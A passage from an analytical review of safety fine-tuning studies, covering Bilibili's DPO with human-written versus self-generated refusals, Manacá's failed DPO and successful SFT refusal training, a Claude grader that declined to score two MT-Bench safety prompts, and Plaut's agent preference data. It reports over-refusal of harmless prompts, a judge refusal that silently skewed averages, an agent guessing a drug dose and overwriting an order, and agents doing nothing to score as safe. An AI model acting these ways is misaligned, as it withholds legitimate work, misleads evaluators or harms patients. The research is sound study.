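| Writer of rejected responses | the target | outside sources, or the target | any of 27 models |
| Labeller | rule | rule | Qwen3-32B or GPT-5 mini |
| Evidence on the data's source | stated reasons and one example | counts for one attempt of three | no direct test |

### Human-written refusals and the model's own

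After SFT, Bilibili's developers built more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction-following and safety, then ran one pass of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. In the safety pairs, the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer. The chosen response was either a human-written refusal or one generated by the SFT model with a system prompt to refuse.

According to the *Index SLM Technical Report*, training on human-written refusals, which had high perplexity for the model, made it refuse too often and forget earlier abilities. Training on the model's own refusals had neither side effect.

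An appendix gives both refusals for the prompt "How do I create a harmful computer virus?" The human-written one apologizes, says it can't answer "for now" and invites another question. The model's own refusal declines to give steps, explains what viruses do, says that spreading them is illegal, and suggests antivirus software and regular backups.

The human-written refusal mentions nothing from the prompt, so it would fit any request, including a harmless one. Generic wording increased over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiment, so the extra refusals at Bilibili could come from that rather than from human authorship. A fairer comparison would have used human refusals as specific as the model's.

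The forgetting is easier to connect with perplexity. If the model gives a chosen token probability $p$, DPO's push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.2 gets eight times the push of one with a probability of 0.9, so improbable text changes the model more. Xie and colleagues measured something similar with SFT, where a model kept far more of its arithmetic ability when trained on refusals it had reworded itself.

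Bilibili published no perplexities, refusal rates or measures of forgetting for either version. Its only scores from before and after DPO come from an in-house test of more than 300 prompts, with no safety category. The average rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3, but the knowledge score fell from 2.218 to 2.123. These scores are only for the version with the model's own refusals, so they don't measure the effect of the human-written refusals. The comparison is best read as the engineers' judgment after seeing both results, and it deserves some weight because it agrees with Xie and colleagues' figures.

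The developers also don't describe checking whether the SFT model's ordinary answer was harmful. Where the model already refused, the pair would contain two refusals, and training on such pairs lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### Three failed attempts with DPO

Manacá's developers trained it from scratch on Brazilian Portuguese. After ordinary SFT, the second-generation model handled only about 1% to 3% of harmful prompts safely. Menezes and colleagues describe three attempts to change this kind of behavior with DPO, the first two on the earlier generation:

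- Pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese dataset, none of them written by Manacá. The model over-optimized without becoming safer.
- Pairs in which Manacá wrote both the refusal and the harmful answer.
- About 28,400 pairs from GigaVerbo's second version, along with another public dataset. These didn't make the model safe either.

Detailed results exist only for the self-generated pairs. A first run of 24 updates barely changed the model. In the second run, mentioned earlier, which used 153 updates and a higher learning rate, the model ranked its pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. It also complied with all four of the training prompts the researchers tried.

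The reward margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards and has no upper limit, though Menezes and colleagues call the run's margin of about 1 perfect. A margin of 1.03 gives a DPO loss of about 0.31, only a little over halfway from the starting value of 0.69 to zero. In Wang and colleagues' direct pairings, the loss fell almost to zero.

The average reward of the chosen refusals was 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this means their log-probability had risen by 8.5 on average, making a typical refusal about 5,000 times as probable. But if a refusal has 40 tokens and the rise is spread evenly, each token becomes only 24% more probable. A first token with a probability of 1% would go to about 1.2%, and the model would still nearly always begin by complying. This fits the researchers' emphasis on the first token. It also suggests that the training was too weak, so the result doesn't show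 that DPO on self-generated pairs is bound to fail.

The source of the pairs is unlikely to explain all three failures. In the harmful part of GigaVerbo's second version, Qwen2.5-32B wrote the chosen refusals, and a copy of that model that doesn't refuse wrote the rejected answers. Dineen and colleagues built pairs the same way with Llama, and their target became much safer. Their target, like Kumar and colleagues', came from a model that had learned to refuse and later stopped refusing, whereas Manacá had never learned to refuse. DPO may restore a suppressed behavior more easily than it creates a new one, but settings and scores are missing for two of the attempts, so other explanations are possible.

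### Refusals as direct targets

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals worked in both generations. In the first, it raised refusals of new harmful prompts from 0% to 75% and refusals of harmless prompts from 2.9% to 8.8%, according to the model card, *Manacá-1B-Instruct* by menezesbruno. The test had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so these changes amount to twelve more correct refusals and two more wrong ones.

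For the second generation, the researchers trained on 1,539 refusals together with helpful answers to sensitive but harmless requests and general instruction data. They don't identify who wrote the refusals. Three versions used the same refusals but different amounts of the other data:

| Version | General data in the mix | Helpful answers | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
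| Second | 10.6% | 145 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Third | 48.7% | 145 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| Fourth | 48.3% | 280 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The extra helpful answers in the fourth version included repeated examples of supporting someone in a crisis, which the third version had sometimes refused to do.

Menezes and colleagues then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then went up to 11.8% at 60%. That increase is two prompts out of 34 from a single training run, so it may be noise.

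The fourth version handled 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts safely and refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. A phrase-based check had counted six of the responses to harmful prompts as failures. The researchers read them and found that four were refusals in unexpected words and one was a harmful answer. The sixth is unexplained. The SFT result is therefore much better supported than the DPO failures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the refusal examples and the rest of the data changed too.

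### A judge that gave no score

The researchers also used Claude to grade answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark with six safety prompts. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six. The service returned these refusals as normal responses rather than errors, so the software left those prompts out and averaged the other four. Eight earlier reports from the project had the same gap before anyone noticed.

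Manacá averaged 9.0 out of 10 on the four prompts that Claude graded, but its average over all six could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3, depending on the two missing scores. The results on the 218 harmful prompts don't have this problem, because Claude didn't grade them.

The same failure could damage preference data. If a judge declines to compare responses to the most dangerous prompts and the software skips those pairs, the target model never trains on them. Menezes and colleagues now report the number of graded answers beside each average and recommend recording every refusal by a judge.

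### Agent data from 27 models

The models in Plaut's study act as agents that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a file manager or a hospital's record system. The 144 tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, so safety in these tasks means avoiding harmful actions, and an outright refusal can be unsafe. When one user asked for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order.

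Each of the 27 models (counting differently compressed copies of a model separately) attempted every task once, producing 3,888 transcripts. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini each scored every transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. For each judge, Plaut paired transcripts of the same task and kept every pair whose scores differed by at least two points. This gave 11,073 safety pairs from Qwen's scores and 13,380 from GPT-5 mini's.

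The pool at first contained only open-weight models. None of them scored well on safety, and safety training needed many safe examples, so Plaut added nine OpenAI models. The table averages the published scores by group:

| Generators | Models | Safety, Qwen / GPT-5 mini as judge | Helpfulness, Qwen / GPT-5 mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 18 | 1.6 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 family | 4 | 1.7 / 1.5 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
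| GPT-5 family | 5 | 2.4 / 2.1 | 2.5 / 2.6 |

A safety pair needs a chosen transcript with a score of 2 or 3 and a rejected one with a score of 0 or 1, so the GPT-5 models probably wrote far more of the chosen transcripts than of the rejected ones. If, for example, they wrote 50% of the chosen transcripts and 5% of the rejected ones, then by Curci and colleagues' formula, someone who could recognize a GPT-5 model's writing but knew nothing about safety would pick the chosen transcript 72.5% of the time. The pool would then behave partly like a fixed pair, even though a judge labeled every transcript on its merits.

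Plaut ran two checks, but neither addresses this link. The first left Mistral NeMo 12B, one of the four targets, out of the pool and showed that the results didn't depend on a target learning from its own transcripts. The second graded each trained model with the judge that hadn't labeled its data, to guard against one judge's quirks. But both judges rated the GPT-5 models safest, so both sets of labels contain the same association. The paper describes no attempt to balance the generators across the chosen and rejected sides. Pairing two transcripts from the same model wasn't possible, since each model attempted each task only once.

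### Safety gains and lost helpfulness

The targets did learn safer behavior, whatever else they picked up. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B asked the user to confirm the dose instead of guessing it. This table averages the published results over the four targets and both judges, for tasks that weren't in the training data and with $\beta$ at 0.05:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
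| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both scores combined | 2.13 | 1.67 |

A full-point gain in safety is too large for style to explain, because the judges graded what the agents did with their tools. But the target models did not become both safe and helpful, as the GPT-5 models were. Across all the training set-ups, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.77$).

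One simple explanation is that an agent that does nothing usually gets full marks for safety, so stopping early is an easy way to match the chosen transcripts. Combining the two scores should have discouraged this, but few transcripts were much better on the combined score, and those datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs. A link between a transcript's generator and its label could also have led the model to learn superficial habits. The study does not separate these possible causes.

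Plaut's main finding is that safety training survives later helpfulness training. The measure compares the models trained on safety and then helpfulness with those trained on only one of the two:

$$\frac{2.24-1.48}{2.39-1.48}=0.84$$

So 84% of the safety gain remained. But helpfulness training by itself left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22, so the second stage may have been too weak to undo much of the safety gain from the first. Plaut doubts that ineffective helpfulness training explains the result but hasn't ruled it out.
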